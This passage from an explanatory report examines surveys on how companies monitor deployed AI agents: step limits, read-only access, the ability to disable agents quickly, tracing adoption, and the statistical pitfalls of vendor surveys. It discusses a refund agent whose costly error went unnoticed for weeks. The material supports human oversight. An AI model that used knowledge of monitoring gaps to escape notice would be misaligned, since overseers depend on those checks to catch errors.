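Pan and colleagues also found that most deployed agents had little freedom. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows whose structure developers had set in advance. In the questionnaire, 68% of 60 respondents said their agent could take at most ten steps before it needed a person, and 47% said at most four. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access to data. One of these agents investigated faults in computer systems and wrote reports, and engineers then decided what to change.

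These findings complicate Artefact's warning about older tools. Most of the interviewed teams had written their agents from scratch, so an RPA platform wasn't forcing them into narrow workflows. They chose those workflows for reliability. A company that wants only a narrow agent also has less reason to replace its existing tools, so caution could explain why old tools and narrow agents appear together, even if the tools don't limit the agents.

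An agent with a step limit still needs checks on what its steps do. The refund run took only seven steps, so it would have finished before a ten-step limit brought in an employee.

The study covers 2025, and agents can now work on their own for much longer, so the typical limits may have risen. The researchers found respondents through Berkeley's events, an online course and professional networks. Their main results include only agents that had reached pilot or production use, which leaves out most failures, such as agents that teams abandoned because they couldn't see what was going wrong. The researchers advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

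One result comes close to measuring satisfaction, but with agents rather than the tools that monitor them. Of the people who had compared their agent with another solution, such as ordinary software or human work, 83% preferred the agent. Only 39% had made the comparison, so the 83% probably represents 10 out of 12 people. They had all helped build the agents they were judging.

### IBM's 38 practitioners

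Moshkovich and colleagues at IBM asked 38 practitioners more directly about tools, in a survey published in March 2025 alongside their experiment on how much an agent's path varies. Sixty per cent said current analytics didn't meet their needs, and 77% struggled to find the root cause of a problem. When asked what they most wanted from analytics, 76% chose a better understanding of the agent's flow, meaning the path it takes through its tasks.

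Two-thirds of the practitioners also complained that agents didn't follow instructions, and 63% that agents picked the wrong tool. This makes the 60% harder to interpret, because someone frustrated with an agent that ignores instructions may blame the monitoring tool for being slow to show why, even if the tool recorded everything it could.

The complaint that analytics fall short on root causes is believable, because even the strongest models of 2026 identify the decisive step in a failed run only about half the time. A developer can have a full trace and still not know which of its 200 spans matters.

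The survey is too small to support many more conclusions. Each person counts for 2.6 percentage points, and the margin of error from chance alone is up to 16 points either way. No whole number of people out of 38 comes to 77%, so some respondents may have skipped that question. IBM's team also used the survey to argue for new methods of agent analytics, which it proposed in the same paper. The answers are now more than 18 months old, and the practitioners were judging products that did not yet have several of the features described earlier, such as automatic grouping of similar runs and proposed fixes.

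### Surveys by companies that sell monitoring

Vendors can reach far more people than academics can, but their surveys are also marketing, because a finding that companies lack good monitoring helps them sell monitoring products. Pan and colleagues note that industry reports on agents typically explain too little about their methods.

| Company | What it sells | Sample or result | What it leaves open |
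|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | LangSmith, a purpose-built tool | 89% have some observability, 62% have detailed tracing | Whether the traces help anyone find mistakes |
| Cleanlab | Software that catches unreliable AI answers | Fewer than one in three are satisfied | Which kinds of tool disappointed the rest |
| Monte Carlo | Monitoring for data and agents | 260 people who build agents. Of those who deployed too early, 36% can't quickly disable an agent | The share among all 260 |
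| Dynatrace | A DevOps monitoring tool, and now Arize | 919 leaders | Whether the people who read the traces would agree with them |

LangChain's 89% counts respondents with "some observability", which could mean little more than a log with start and end times. Such a log would have shown the refund run as a success. The 62% counts respondents with detailed tracing, which is closer to what the shop needs. If all of them also count as having some observability, then 27% of respondents have only a more basic kind and 11% have none. The 62% is better evidence that companies can see what their agents do, but it doesn't show whether the traces include message content or whether anyone reads them.

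Monte Carlo's 36% figure for those who can't quickly switch off an agent covers only builders who said they had deployed too early, so it doesn't apply to companies in general. If half of the 260 respondents were in that group, the 36% would be about 47 people, or 18% of the whole sample. The other half might be better prepared, but the figure doesn't cover them.

Dynatrace surveyed 919 leaders, the largest sample size reported here, which gives a margin of sampling error of about three percentage points. But a director may be pleased with the contract for a monitoring product, while the on-call engineer knows that half the agents aren't connected to it. The builders Monte Carlo surveyed are closer to the daily work, though they may know less about cost or other departments. Differences between the two surveys could therefore come from the respondents' jobs rather than the tools.

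A large sample doesn't help if the wrong people answer. A vendor that recruits through its own mailing list or social media will mostly reach people who are already interested in its kind of product. If *p* is the true share of teams that have observability, and those teams are *k* times as likely as others to answer, then the share in the survey will be

*kp* ÷ (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

If teams with observability were three times as likely to respond as teams without it, a true share of 73% would appear as 89%. Doubling the number of respondents would not correct this bias, although it would make the estimate more precise. Nobody outside LangChain can say how large the effect was in its survey, but the true figure is probably lower than 89%.

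### How most teams can have tools and few be satisfied

LangChain's high adoption figures and Cleanlab's low satisfaction figures could both be accurate. Among 100 teams matching LangChain's figures, 89 would have some observability and 62 would have detailed tracing. If half of the teams with detailed tracing were satisfied, and no other teams were, 31 teams would be satisfied, which is fewer than one in three.

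The shop could answer both surveys in this way. It has observability and detailed tracing, because it records every run of its refund agent. But it learned of the £600 refund weeks later from an accountant, so a manager would probably say the shop was not satisfied, even though the trace of the refund had been complete all along.

Several things could make this common. Turning on tracing is easier than agreeing on what counts as a correct answer, which the companies in Artefact's study found hard. Teams also need some record when an agent misbehaves, so they will keep using a tool they dislike. A tool that works well may also make its owner less satisfied at first, because it reveals mistakes nobody had noticed.

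The two surveys also had different respondents and questions, so subtracting one percentage from the other would be meaningless. The comparison with IBM's result has the same problem. If 60% say that analytics don't meet their needs, at most 40% say that they do, which is roughly in line with Cleanlab's figure. But "not satisfied" can include people with no strong opinion, and fewer people usually say they are satisfied when a survey offers a neutral answer.

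The low scores are a reason to doubt any vendor who claims to have solved its customers' problems, but they don't favour a particular kind of replacement. Cleanlab's figure could support an RPA vendor's argument that purpose-built tools have disappointed their users, or a purpose-built vendor's argument that companies have made do with old tools for too long.

### Why these surveys can't rank the families

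None of the results above shows whether a company's choice of tool family is related to how well it supervises its agents. Pan and colleagues came close to collecting the data needed to check this. They asked production teams to rate their return on investment and name their agent framework, but didn't ask which monitoring tool they used.

Adding that question would help but wouldn't settle the matter, because companies choose their tools for reasons that also affect the outcome. In this invented survey, 200 companies, half with simple agents and half with complex ones, report whether they are satisfied.

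| Kind of agent | Extended an existing tool: satisfied | Bought a purpose-built tool: satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Complex | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

For both simple and complex agents, buyers of purpose-built tools were more often satisfied than organisations that extended an existing tool. They appear much less satisfied in the bottom row only because most of them had complex agents, which are harder to supervise. With different invented numbers, the overall figures could just as easily mislead in favour of purpose-built tools, for instance if richer companies bought them and also employed more reviewers.

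An analyst can correct for a difference like this if the survey measures it. But the survey would have to cover many such differences, including the agent's task, the number of runs, the consequences of a mistake, the skill of the staff and how long the tool has been in place. Some of these are hard to measure in a questionnaire, and splitting 38 or even 260 respondents by all of them would soon leave groups of two or three people.

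Self-selection adds errors that this correction can't remove. People who have just chosen a product may defend it, and people who regret their choice may be the most eager to complain. Companies that gave up on agents have little reason to fill in a survey about monitoring them. If one family of tools often led companies to give up, its remaining users would look unusually satisfied.

Better evidence would come from following the same companies before and after they change tools, or from randomly assigning different tools to similar teams. A large company with many agents could run a small version of the second test by randomly splitting similar agents between two products for three months, planting the same mistakes in both groups, and comparing how many the staff monitoring each group found and how quickly. This would also reveal missed mistakes, which don't affect satisfaction ratings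 if users never hear about them.

A company with a single agent could keep its own record of who noticed each mistake, which record revealed it, how many days had passed and how much money was lost. If customers and accountants keep finding wrong refunds first, the monitoring isn't working, however much the developers like the product. The number of known mistakes may well rise after monitoring improves, so the delay and who noticed are more useful measures.
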